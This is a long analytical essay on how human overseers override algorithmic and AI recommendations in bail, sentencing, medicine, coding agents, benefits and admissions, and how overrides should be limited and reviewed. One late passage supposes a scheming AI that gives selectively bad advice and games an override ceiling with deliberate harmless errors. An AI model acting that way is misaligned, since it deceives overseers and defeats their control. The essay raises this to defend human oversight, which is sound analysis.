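Suppose a defendant has a 20 percent chance of misconduct, for which the judge would suffer 40 units of blame. Money bail has a 50 percent chance of keeping him in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 10 units. The judge's expected loss is then 8 units with lenient bail and 5 with money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If the judge can point to the legislature's recommendation after a bad outcome, the blame might fall to 20 units. The expected loss from lenient bail would then be only 4 units, and the judge would release him despite seeing his risk as unchanged.

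The results fit this account, but they also fit others. Judges may have thought they should do what the legislature asked, or may have wanted to avoid giving a reason. Albright shows that information was not the only cause but doesn't separate these possibilities. The study also doesn't show that judges should have rejected the recommendation more often, because it measures how their decisions changed, not whether they improved. Judges still required money in roughly half the cases where the law recommended otherwise.

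The legislature's choice of cut-off shows how much influence the designer of a recommendation can have. About 90 percent of defendants qualified for the lenient recommendation, although judges had been giving lenient bail to only 32 percent. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4. With a low enough cut-off, the same predictions could have led judges to require money more often.

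### Blame for an override

A rule that requires reasons only for departures, as Kentucky's did, makes departing more work, as it also is for federal judges. It also creates a record that others can quote if the decision goes wrong. Someone who follows the recommendation leaves no such record and can share the blame with whoever designed it. Suppose a judge thinks that following the recommendation would do 6 units of harm and overriding it would do 5. If the burden of giving a reason counts as another 2 units, the judge will follow the recommendation. The presumption in *Rita* that a within-range sentence is reasonable favours compliance in a similar way.

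In Kentucky the recommendation was lenient, so it worked against judges' usual reason to be strict, which is fear of blame. A recommendation to detain would add to that fear, because a judge who released someone against advice would have nobody to share the blame with. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man whose low bail went against his risk assessment was released and went on to kill. But fear of blame doesn't always make judges comply, since the bail judges in the previous section rejected most of their tool's recommendations to detain.

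Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that measured this kind of blame. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in invented malpractice cases, including one in which a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

| What the mock jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
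|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist in the experiment made the same mistake each time, but jurors were much harsher if the AI had been right. Like real malpractice trials, the experiment covers only overrides that turned out badly. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm leaves no injured patient to sue. Radiologists therefore have a reason to order another scan whenever the AI flags something, even if they are confident it is wrong, and patients bear the worry and cost of the extra tests.

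Jurors don't penalise every override, though. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient was harmed. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, and participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale.

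When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave doctors who accepted it an average of 5.45 and doctors who rejected it 4.74. Germans gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the American averages were not clearly different, at 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting, and the German results were similar. So a doctor who rejects unusual advice to give standard care may face little extra legal risk. The risk is greater when a doctor rejects a recommendation that matches normal practice, even with a good reason to think the patient is an exception.

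### Admissions officers and an uncertain score

Experts don't always follow the score they see. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a highly selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. The researchers built two similarly accurate models that scored each applicant's chance of admission from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants, and those scores differed by about two points on average. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. The officers did not see the other score or any measure of uncertainty.

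If the officers relied heavily on the score, applicants would have had a better chance of admission when the higher of their two scores was shown. The university admitted about 4.4 percent of applicants whose higher score was shown and 4.0 percent of those whose lower score was shown, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects of more than about one percentage point. But only 4 percent of these applicants get in, so one extra point would raise their admission rate by about a quarter, not far below the relative effect in Kentucky. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it first appears.

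The officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have used it but sensibly ignored small differences. Either would be easier at this university than in Kentucky, because the score was meant to help officers decide which files deserved attention. It did not recommend a decision, so officers didn't have to justify disagreeing with it. Lee and colleagues didn't vary these conditions, so they can't say which mattered. They also didn't test whether officers could spot a bad score, since neither model was known to be worse.

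### What a low override rate can hide

Coding agents have some of the lowest known override rates. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nearly all the commands may be fine, or users may have stopped reading them.

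The override rate depends on three quantities:

override rate = share of wrong recommendations × share of those the overseer rejects + share of right recommendations × share of those the overseer rejects

With invented numbers, very different systems can have the same rate:

| | Good system, alert overseer | Poor system, inattentive overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong | 2% | 15% |
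| Wrong ones the overseer rejects | 90% | 14% |
| Right ones the overseer rejects | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| **Override rate** | **3%** | **3%** |
| **Wrong recommendations accepted, per 100** | **0.2** | **13** |

Other published figures on coding agents are ambiguous too. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, but they may reject a plan because they want something different, which requires less vigilance than spotting a dangerous command. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports that the share of agents' proposed code changes that end up in a project ranges from 43 percent for Google's Jules to 92 percent for Claude Code. It warns that a high figure may mean the agent merged its own changes without human review.

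Approval rates also miss other kinds of oversight. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) summarises an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent work without asking permission about 20 percent of the time and experienced users over 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. They may have been choosing when to step in, though the figures don't show whether they chose well.

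Planted errors give a more direct answer, because researchers know which recommendations are wrong. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected it. About 17 percent rejected it when it appeared early in the session, but only about 5 percent did when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Fatigue seems to make people worse at catching dangerous commands, but it can't be the main cause, since about five out of six testers failed to reject the command even early in the session.

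Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated checker, which blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The testers caught six that the checker missed, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic was using these results to justify making the checker its default. The testers may have been careless because they were not risking their own code, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, finds it convincing that people who must keep clicking "OK" will stop checking, but points out that the automated checker still lets 11 percent through.

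Some errors occur without anyone planting them, such as the wrong scores in Allegheny County and the miscalculated sentencing recommendations in Maryland. These errors test people in their real jobs, but researchers can't choose how serious or obvious they are. When researchers plant an error, they need to choose it carefully, because an overseer who catches an absurd command may still miss a plausible one.

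Another test is to have overseers record their own judgment before they see the recommendation. Suppose a radiologist's first reading differs from the AI's in 20 of 100 scans, and she switches to the AI's answer in 18 of them. Her final override rate is 2 percent, but her first readings show that she had formed her own view. If later results show that she switched just as readily when the AI was wrong as when it was right, she was deferring to it without telling good advice from bad.

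*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Wrong advice affected people's judgments, particularly if they saw it before making their own. Recording a judgment before seeing the advice may therefore reduce undue influence as well as reveal it.

Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's recommendation may also protect the overseer from blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up to the mock-juror study with 282 participants. The radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 percent of jurors found that he had failed in his duty of care if he read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53 percent if he had also read it beforehand.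 AJMC (2026) points out that the study doesn't show whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI misses the problem too. The extra reading also takes time, and a radiologist who has to record an opinion on every scan may start to rush the first reading.

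## Ways to set the scope of an override right

Some overseers accept bad recommendations and others reject good ones, so giving everyone more discretion would help in some offices and do harm in others. Before an organisation sets limits, it should distinguish stopping an AI system, as when a developer halts a coding agent that is deleting files, from substituting a different decision, as when a judge detains a man despite an AI tool's recommendation to release him.

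### The right to stop

Microsoft has recently argued that people should always be able to stop an AI system. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft set of rules for the company's own models, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends it to guide development in 2027 and beyond. The draft therefore doesn't show how Microsoft's models will behave.

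In an October post, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person halt a model in the middle of a task (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). Engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular piece of code, but they can't trace a model's behaviour to its training data or weights, so Nadella argues that companies should treat a model like any powerful insider, who may make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. He also wants the controls on what a model can reach and do to sit outside the model, which would make it harder for a compromised model to switch them off.

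The balance of harms also favours an unlimited right to stop a system. An overseer needs to know only that something may be wrong, not what the right answer is. Suppose a needless stop does one unit of harm through delay and a timely one prevents 500 units. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of preventing that harm is above 1 in 500, so even a sensible overseer's stops will mostly be false alarms. If an employer rationed stops, or expected most of them to turn out justified, staff would hesitate in the rare cases that matter most. By contrast, reversing a yes-or-no recommendation improves accuracy only if the recommendation is more likely wrong than right.

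Stopping can also cause harm, though. An agent halted halfway through moving records may leave both copies incomplete, and pausing a benefit payment for a month amounts to refusing it for a month. An organisation therefore has to plan how the system can halt safely and who will look at the case next. The usual limits on substitution can apply after the stop. Without them, a caseworker could refuse claims by pausing them for ever. The power to stop the system also helps only if someone notices the danger, and about six in seven of Anthropic's testers failed to reject a dangerous command shown on their screen.

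Sentencing data are evidence only about substitution, where a person replaces the recommended decision with their own. They don't cover stopping a system, because a guideline does nothing until a judge acts on it, and a judge who rejects the recommended range must still impose a sentence. The figures on departures and disparity are therefore no reason to limit overseers' right to stop an AI system, and they don't show what the downsides of stopping one would be.

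### Ranges, lists and one-way rights

A common way to limit substitution is to let the overseer choose freely inside a range, as the binding federal guidelines did. Overseers can then make small corrections without paperwork but cannot stray far. Economic theory supports this design when the overseer's aims are close to the organisation's. But the range can be in the wrong place. If the right sentence for a certain kind of robbery is 80 months, a judge confined to 57 to 71 months will always give a sentence at least nine months too short.

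For a yes-or-no decision, an organisation can set the scope of discretion by a range of scores rather than a range of months. In Allegheny County, the default to investigate a family applies only at the highest risk scores, which leaves hotline workers more freedom with the rest. If an AI system estimated its own uncertainty, overseers could have more freedom in cases where the system was unsure. This would not help when the system was confident but wrong, so those cases would need some other exception.

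Rule-makers can limit overrides to a list of permitted grounds, as the federal manual did until November 2025. Overseers then know which facts can justify a departure, and reviewers can check each departure against the list. But rule-makers can list only the facts they have thought of. They may also write entries so broad that they restrict nobody. In Kentucky, for example, judges could override a bail recommendation with the words "flight risk".

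Listed grounds can also be poor predictors. US federal probation officers use a risk score to decide how closely to supervise people after conviction. They can override it, and policy lists some grounds for doing so, such as a sex offence or severe mental illness. *Risk Assessment Overrides* studied the practice and found no improvement in prediction. Officers may have aims besides prediction, such as reassuring the public. Still, a ground that covers everyone in a category is a correction to the formula, so it would be better to include it there, where researchers can test whether it helps.

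Some systems allow overrides in one direction only. Under a mandatory minimum, a judge can impose a longer sentence but seldom a shorter one. Similarly, under a California law in force since January 2025, health insurers may use software to help approve care, but only a licensed clinician can refuse it as medically unnecessary. One-way overrides make sense when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, or when overseers all share the same bias.

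A one-way override right shifts the average decision in the permitted direction, even if the overseers are unbiased. In the earlier model with no shared error, the recommendation is 64 months and judges move 47 percent of the way towards their own view. If they may only increase the sentence, the average rises by about 1.6 months, although 64 was right on average. The mean squared error falls from 36 to 27.6, which is half the improvement they would achieve if they could move both ways.

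### Second signatures and earned discretion

An employer can also require a second person to approve an override, as Allegheny County does when a hotline worker wants to close a high-scoring case.

Suppose 60 of every 100 proposed overrides would correct a mistake and 40 would create one. Allowing them all would produce a net gain of 20 correct decisions. If a supervisor instead approves 90 percent of the good ones and half of the bad ones, 54 good and 20 bad overrides go through, and the net gain rises to 34. But asking for approval takes time and may be embarrassing. If these burdens lead workers to drop 41 percent of their proposals, good and bad alike, the net gain falls back to about 20.

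The benefit also depends on how independent the supervisor is. A supervisor who reads the worker's conclusion first may simply agree with it, and a busy one may approve everything or nothing. Having the supervisor judge the case before hearing the worker's view is a better check, but it takes more time.

Since some bail judges used their discretion much better than others, and kept doing so over time, an organisation could give more freedom to overseers with good records. Texas does something like this for doctors. Under a 2021 law, an insurer that has approved at least 90 percent of a doctor's recent requests for a particular service must stop requiring advance approval for it. Doctors who qualify save time, and all doctors have a reason to make careful requests.

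However, the Texas test measures how often the insurer agreed with the doctor, not how often the doctor was right. A doctor who never asked for anything unusual would pass easily. Scoring people on outcomes would be fairer but slower. After 100 checked overrides, the margin of error on a 60 percent success rate is about 10 points either way, so the overseer might be no better than chance. At the bail judges' override rate of 18 percent, 100 overrides take about 550 cases, and many of the outcomes can't be observed because of the selective labels problem. Earned discretion is therefore most practical where cases are numerous and the right answer soon becomes known, as in weather forecasting.

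### Ceilings on the override rate

A ceiling limits how often people may override, whatever their reasons. In American juvenile detention, guidance from the Annie E. Casey Foundation's reform programme suggests keeping overrides of the risk tool to about 15 to 20 percent. In Virginia, according to Riley, state guidelines require the pretrial officers who prepare risk reports for judges to override no more than 15 percent of recommendations.

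A ceiling on the override rate is easy to enforce, because a manager only has to count overrides. It also stops overseers from quietly abandoning the tool. But the right number of overrides depends on how good the recommendations are. In the earlier illustration, sensible judges departed from a sound range 9 percent of the time and from a range that was six months too low 31 percent of the time. A 15 percent ceiling would not affect the judges with the sound range, but it would force those with the faulty one to follow it in about half the cases where they should depart from it. A ceiling also hides sudden rises in overrides, which are one of the few warnings that a tool has gone wrong.

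A much tighter limit on overrides became the subject of a lawsuit. NaviHealth, part of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, down from 3 percent. Staff who did not risked discipline, according to STAT. UnitedHealth has denied that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide.

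For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it would rule out changing the prediction by even a day. If it applied to a caseload, staff could give one patient an extra week only by shortening other patients' stays, whether or not those patients had recovered. A limit on total distance from the recommendation can therefore harm patients whose cases are unrelated to the override.

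Patients' families sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

### How to spend a limited number of overrides

When the number of overrides is capped, an overseer who uses one today may not have one left tomorrow. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out the best way to use a fixed number of overrides over a fixed number of cases. Their example is a caseworker who places homeless households. The default rule gives a scarce place to the neediest household, but the caseworker may know that another would benefit more. The gain from an override is that extra benefit.

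The best policy is to compare each gain with the value of saving the override:

override now if: gain in this case > (expected future gain with this override still available − expected future gain without it)

Suppose a caseworker has two cases and can override the AI's recommendation in only one. In half of all cases, overriding brings no gain. In the other half, the gain follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, so small gains are more common than large ones. Saving the override for the second case is therefore worth 5 on average, and the caseworker should use it on the first case only if the gain there is more than 5.

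The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.607, or about 30 percent. With this distribution, gains above 5 average 15. The expected total is therefore 0.303 × 15 + 0.697 × 5, which is 8.0.

| Policy for two cases | Expected gain | Average number of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| One override, used at the first chance | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| One override, used on the first case only for a gain above 5 | 8.0 | 0.65 |
| One override, with both gains known in advance | 8.75 | 0.75 |
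| No limit | 10 | 1 |

The limit of one override for every two cases equals the average number that a caseworker would use without a limit. Even under the best policy, it loses a fifth of the possible gain, because in a quarter of pairs both cases deserve an override and in another quarter neither does. A longer counting period reduces this loss. With 10 overrides for 20 cases, a caseworker who overrides in every deserving case until none are left loses only about 9 percent of the possible gain, compared with 25 percent when the limit is one in two. An employer that wants a ceiling should therefore apply it over a year rather than a week.

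Pokharel and colleagues also prove that the size of the stakes doesn't affect how often the best policy uses an override. If every gain were ten times larger, the value of saving an override would be too, so the caseworker would make the same choices. But the shape of the distribution does matter. If most gains are modest and a few are enormous, the caseworker should save the override more often. With one such distribution, the caseworker should override the first of two cases 20 percent of the time instead of 30.

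In this model the caseworker always knows the true gain, so a limit can only do harm. The usual reason for having one is that overseers make mistakes or ignore harm to others, such as the loss of consistency. In the example, the limit reduces the average number of overrides from 1 to 0.65 and loses about 2 units of gain. It is therefore worth having only if each override does more than about 5.6 units of harm that the caseworker ignores, which is over half the average benefit of a useful override. An employer who can't identify harm of that size should probably look for another way to improve overrides.

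Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers chose between an emergency shelter and transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. The caseworkers had no algorithm, so the researchers trained a small decision tree on 34 facts about each household to reproduce the usual choices, and counted any placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an override.

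Overrides varied with the supply of places. The odds that a caseworker sent someone to a shelter against the tree's prediction were 19 percent lower when about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, and 16 percent higher when about six more than usual had left the shelters. The odds of any override were also 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and overrides were more common in October, when the federal financial year begins, than in most later months. An overseer with a fixed budget, whose gains vary little from case to case, would also spend it early.

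This evidence only weakly supports the model. The caseworkers had a limited number of beds but no known limit on overrides, and people would react to empty beds even without thinking about an override budget. Households that had waited all weekend may have been in worse condition, which would explain the Monday pattern. The researchers also couldn't observe the gains, so the data don't show whether any override helped. Some of the "overrides" may be cases where the tree misjudged the usual practice.

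### Staff who change the inputs

People who aren't allowed to change a recommendation can often change the information behind it, as some of Virginia's pretrial officers admitted doing. Some of these changes are unintentional because the definitions are loose. In one office, Riley met an officer who used the state manual's threshold of 20 hours of work a week and a colleague who thought it was 30. The manual also lists past drug treatment as a possible sign of drug abuse but doesn't specify how recent the treatment must be.

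Other changes were deliberate. If a defendant was just short of a recommendation for release, one officer would change the answers to see whether the recommendation changed. It usually didn't, but when it did, the officer sometimes kept the new answers if they seemed legitimate. Officers could also avoid the 15 percent ceiling by leaving the recommendation alone and writing a note to the court about aggravating or mitigating circumstances. The note might persuade the judge, but it did not count as an override.

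Officers also worried about blame. One officer recommended detention for people accused of rape, whatever the tool advised, so that any decision to release them would be the judge's. Another office printed a disclaimer on its reports saying that the recommendations came from a computer and did not reflect anyone's opinion. A tighter limit on overrides would not remove these motives, and it would make the hidden methods more attractive.

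People whose overrides are restricted do not always change the inputs instead. Freeborn and Hartmann found no sign that federal judges did so after Congress limited their departures from the sentencing guidelines in 2003. Those judges worked from facts that a probation officer had prepared and two opposing lawyers had read, whereas a pretrial officer often interviews the defendant alone in jail and enters the answers afterwards.

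Organisations can make it harder to override a tool covertly by entering false facts if they separate the job of entering facts from the job of making the decision. In Kentucky, state-run call centres calculate the risk scores with a tool that needs no interview. But pretrial officers also write reports on each defendant's money, past conduct and drug use, and Riley notes that these can still sway a judge. Software could also lock the answers before it shows the recommendation, and keep a record of any later correction. Making open overrides easy would help too, because an officer who can openly disagree has less reason to alter a fact. False inputs are worse than open overrides in one important respect, because anyone who later uses the records to improve the tool will learn from the wrong facts.

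### Occasional human decisions

An override right normally lets the overseer choose which cases to decide. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) studies a system that applies a fixed rule in most cases and gives a person full discretion in the rest, which are chosen at random. The reason for this design concerns the people who supply the information, such as borrowers, lobbyists or the parties in a bail hearing, and does not depend on whether the person with discretion is more accurate than the rule.

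Suppose every borrower wants the largest possible loan, and the lender can't check what they report. A lender that always follows a published rule may learn nothing by asking, because borrowers may answer without regard to the truth. If a person sometimes decides instead, that person will try to work out what each answer means, and borrowers have to take this into account.

In the simplest example, a borrower's finances are either weak or strong, and the possible answers are "low" and "high". A coin toss determines whether the rule or a person decides. The rule lends nothing after "low" and the maximum after "high". If some borrowers give each answer, both answers must be equally attractive:

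½ × 0 + ½ × (person's loan after "low") = ½ × 1 + ½ × (person's loan after "high")

This is possible only if the person lends the maximum after "low" and nothing after "high", which would be sensible only if every strong borrower answered "low" and every weak one answered "high". These reversed answers fully reveal which borrowers are strong, but they also make this crude rule wrong in every case it decides. A lender would therefore have to design the rule with the person's reactions in mind. In the best design, which Iakovlev derives for a wider class of problems, the rule decides most cases and human discretion is rare.

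The result depends on strong assumptions. It sets aside the possibility that everyone gives the same answer, and it requires borrowers and lending officers to reason correctly about each other, which real borrowers probably don't do. The more practical lesson is that comparing the accuracy of people and algorithms on existing data can miss an effect of human discretion, because the data might have been less informative if the people supplying it had not expected a human to read it.

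### Facts in place of a recommendation

An organisation could also use AI to choose what the overseer reads instead of recommending a decision. In the hypothetical bail hearing, software might search a long file and show the judge the four years in juvenile custody, the current charge and a few other facts. The judge would then decide without a score to follow or reject.

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models this approach. The algorithm has every fact about a case but can show only a few to the reader, who fills in the rest from general knowledge. A naive reader takes the facts at face value, while a sophisticated reader also considers why the algorithm selected them. For example, if a summary of a job applicant doesn't mention a degree, the sophisticated reader may infer that the applicant doesn't have one.

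Software that selects facts for sophisticated readers can badly mislead naive ones, and finding the best selection for sophisticated readers can be computationally infeasible. Guo and Spiess therefore favour simpler methods that suit naive readers, such as picking the most informative fact, then the next most informative, and so on. They tested this on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, using a simulated reader. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the reader's loss by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also beat showing all 43 facts other than the price, because a usually informative fact can mislead readers about an unusual house.

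No human took part in that test, so it doesn't show how real overseers would respond. One advantage over AI-written summaries is that the facts come straight from the file and the overseer can check them. The overseer also wouldn't be swayed by a recommended number. But without recommendations, decisions would be less consistent and there would be no override rate to monitor. Whoever designs the selection can also still influence decisions. Software that always showed previous arrests but never steady employment could make judges harsher without stating anything false.

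### How the scope should depend on the AI

A scope that suits a published guideline may not suit an AI system, because overseers of an opaque system often can't tell whether it has already counted a fact they have noticed. For example, a judge who didn't know that the robbery guideline already counts the gun might add its five levels again, which would raise the range from 57–71 months to 97–121. Opacity therefore makes overrides worse, but it also increases the need for them by making shared errors harder to find. Showing overseers which facts the system used would help with both problems. If a vendor can't provide that, it seems sensible to limit overrides to those based on facts the system could not have known, such as something a patient said that morning.

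As the earlier model showed, an update that introduces a shared error can suddenly make overrides much more valuable. An organisation could require its vendor to announce each update so that overseers can respond. It could then suspend any ceiling for a few weeks and start new records for overseers with earned discretion. If it finds that the new version is no worse, it can restore the old limits.

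Rising accuracy is a reason to narrow the right to substitute. If a system's yes-or-no answers are right 98 percent of the time, reversing them improves accuracy only in cases where the system is wrong more than half the time, or over 25 times its usual error rate. Few people can identify such cases from general impressions, though a clear error in the inputs would still justify a reversal. The right should be narrowed only for the kinds of cases on which the system has been tested. A model that reads common scans almost perfectly may do much worse on a rare disease or images from an unfamiliar machine.

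All of this assumes that the system's mistakes are accidents. An AI system with aims of its own might give excellent advice on thousands of ordinary cases and bad advice on the few that affected those aims. Its average accuracy would be a poor guide to those few cases, and an overseer who had learned to trust it would be easier to mislead. The system could also exploit a ceiling on overrides. If staff may override 15 of every 100 recommendations, it could make 15 obvious but harmless errors to use up the overrides, then present a bad recommendation that served its aims.

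For such a system, high accuracy alone can't justify narrowing the override right, at least for decisions with serious or irreversible effects. The right to stop the system should remain unlimited, and the system should have no control over who may use it. The overseer should also see facts that the system did not choose. Guo and Spiess assume that the algorithm and the reader share a goal, but point out that a selector with a different goal could deceive by leaving things out. Constantin reports related safeguards in Nadella's principles, under which no model should check its own work and audits should not depend on the model under review.

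### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers both stopping a system and substituting a human decision for its output. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and the courts, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults and stay alert to automation bias. The overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar means.

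When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets no cap on overrides and doesn't prohibit organisations from setting one. However, a target as tight as the one STAT described at naviHealth would be hard to reconcile with giving overseers real authority.

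These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, Article 14 does not apply yet.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest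 the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

An organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person who approves everything. European data protection authorities advise that the human involvement must be meaningful, and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. A bank clerk's formal right to override the score may therefore make no legal difference if the clerk almost always follows it.

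## How reviewers should examine departures

Reviewers can check overseers' decisions either to correct wrong ones before they do harm or to find out how good the overseers and the AI system are. A programme that mixes these purposes can fail at both.

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputed benefits for US veterans, ran a review programme for nearly 15 years, intended both to measure accuracy and to reduce reversals on appeal. Staff lawyers read a random 5 to 10 percent of judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) tested the programme using records of nearly 600,000 cases. Because the drafts were chosen at random, any later difference between them and the rest should come from the review. The study found no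 appreciable difference in appeals or reversals.

Ho and colleagues blame the design, because the Board's accuracy target worked against correcting errors. The Board advertised a 94 percent accuracy rate, which the study found to be wrong, according to Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans* (2019). An office that publishes such a figure has a reason to count few errors. GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, later found that the Board had still not fully assessed the causes of its common errors. Judges who knew that any draft might be picked may still have taken more care over all of them. The study can't rule out this benefit, because comparing picked and unpicked drafts would not detect it.

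### Complaints and random samples

Appeal courts review only the cases someone brings to them. In fiscal year 2011, defendants raised 13,085 sentencing issues on appeal and the government raised 92, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's 2012 report on the effects of *Booker*. Several prosecutors told the Commission they had cut back their appeals against low sentences because the standard of review was so deferential. Complaints can therefore fall because people have given up on the reviewer, even if decisions have not improved.

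People who complain also differ from people who don't. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, non-citizens made up 43.6 percent of the people federal judges sentenced in 2025 but only 16.2 percent of those in sentence appeals. An appeals court that evaluated trial judges by the cases it hears would know little about how they treat non-citizens.

Suppose staff at a benefits office wrongly refuse 100 claims and wrongly approve another 100. If 30 of the people wrongly refused complain, and someone reports one of the wrong approvals, the reviewer sees 30 wrong refusals and one wrong approval. Staff who want to stay out of trouble will learn to approve doubtful claims. Bail judges are under pressure to detain people in doubtful cases, because the public notices mistaken releases.

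Complaints are better than random samples for correcting individual decisions. A 5 percent random sample will miss any given mistake 95 percent of the time, while the person affected knows about it and may have facts that the file lacks. An organisation needs both, but it should count the errors found by each separately and use only the random sample to estimate error rates.

### A sampling plan

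Accepted recommendations can contain most of the mistakes, even when most of them are right, because there are so many of them. Suppose an office handles 20,000 claims a year. An AI system recommends approving or refusing each one, and overseers override 10 percent of its recommendations. In 600 cases, an overseer refuses a claim that the system would have approved. Reviewers have time to read 1,000 files. A simple random sample of that size would include about 30 of the 600 cases, which is too few to learn much from. The office therefore draws a separate random sample from each of four groups.

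| AI recommended | Overseer decided | Cases | Files reviewed | Wrong decisions found | Estimated wrong decisions in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 14,400 | 300 | 9 | 432 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 3,600 | 300 | 24 | 288 |
| Approve | Refuse | 600 | 200 | 80 | 240 |
| Refuse | Approve | 1,400 | 200 | 60 | 420 |

The last column scales each sample up to the size of its group:

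estimated wrong decisions = cases in the group × share of reviewed files that were wrong

The total is 1,380 mistakes, or 6.9 percent of all decisions. Without the scaling, the office would report 173 mistakes in 1,000 files, or 17.3 percent, because it deliberately read so many overrides. Accepted recommendations account for 720 of the 1,380 mistakes, so reviewers who read only overrides would miss more than half.

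Reviewers can use the same sample to assess the AI system. In a yes-or-no decision, every correct override fixes a wrong recommendation. Overseers made 1,340 correct overrides, and the system was wrong about 2,060 times in all, so they reduced the error rate from 10.3 to 6.9 percent. They caught 77 percent of its wrong refusals but only 45 percent of its wrong approvals. Complaints would probably never have revealed that weakness, because claimants rarely complain when their claims are wrongly approved.

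The estimates are rough, especially for the largest group. With 9 mistakes in 300 files, the true number among the 14,400 could be from about 200 to 800. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they mark 3 percent of good decisions as wrong, they would report about 9 mistakes in 300 files even if the overseers made none. A second reviewer should therefore read every file that the first one marks as wrong, mixed with some that the first one passed, without knowing which is which.

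The office should pick the files only after the overseers have decided, so that nobody can take special care over them. Reviewers should see neither the recommendation nor the overseer's decision until they have recorded their own decision. Another AI system could read all 20,000 files and point out suspicious ones, but it may miss the same errors as the first system, so it can't replace the random sample.

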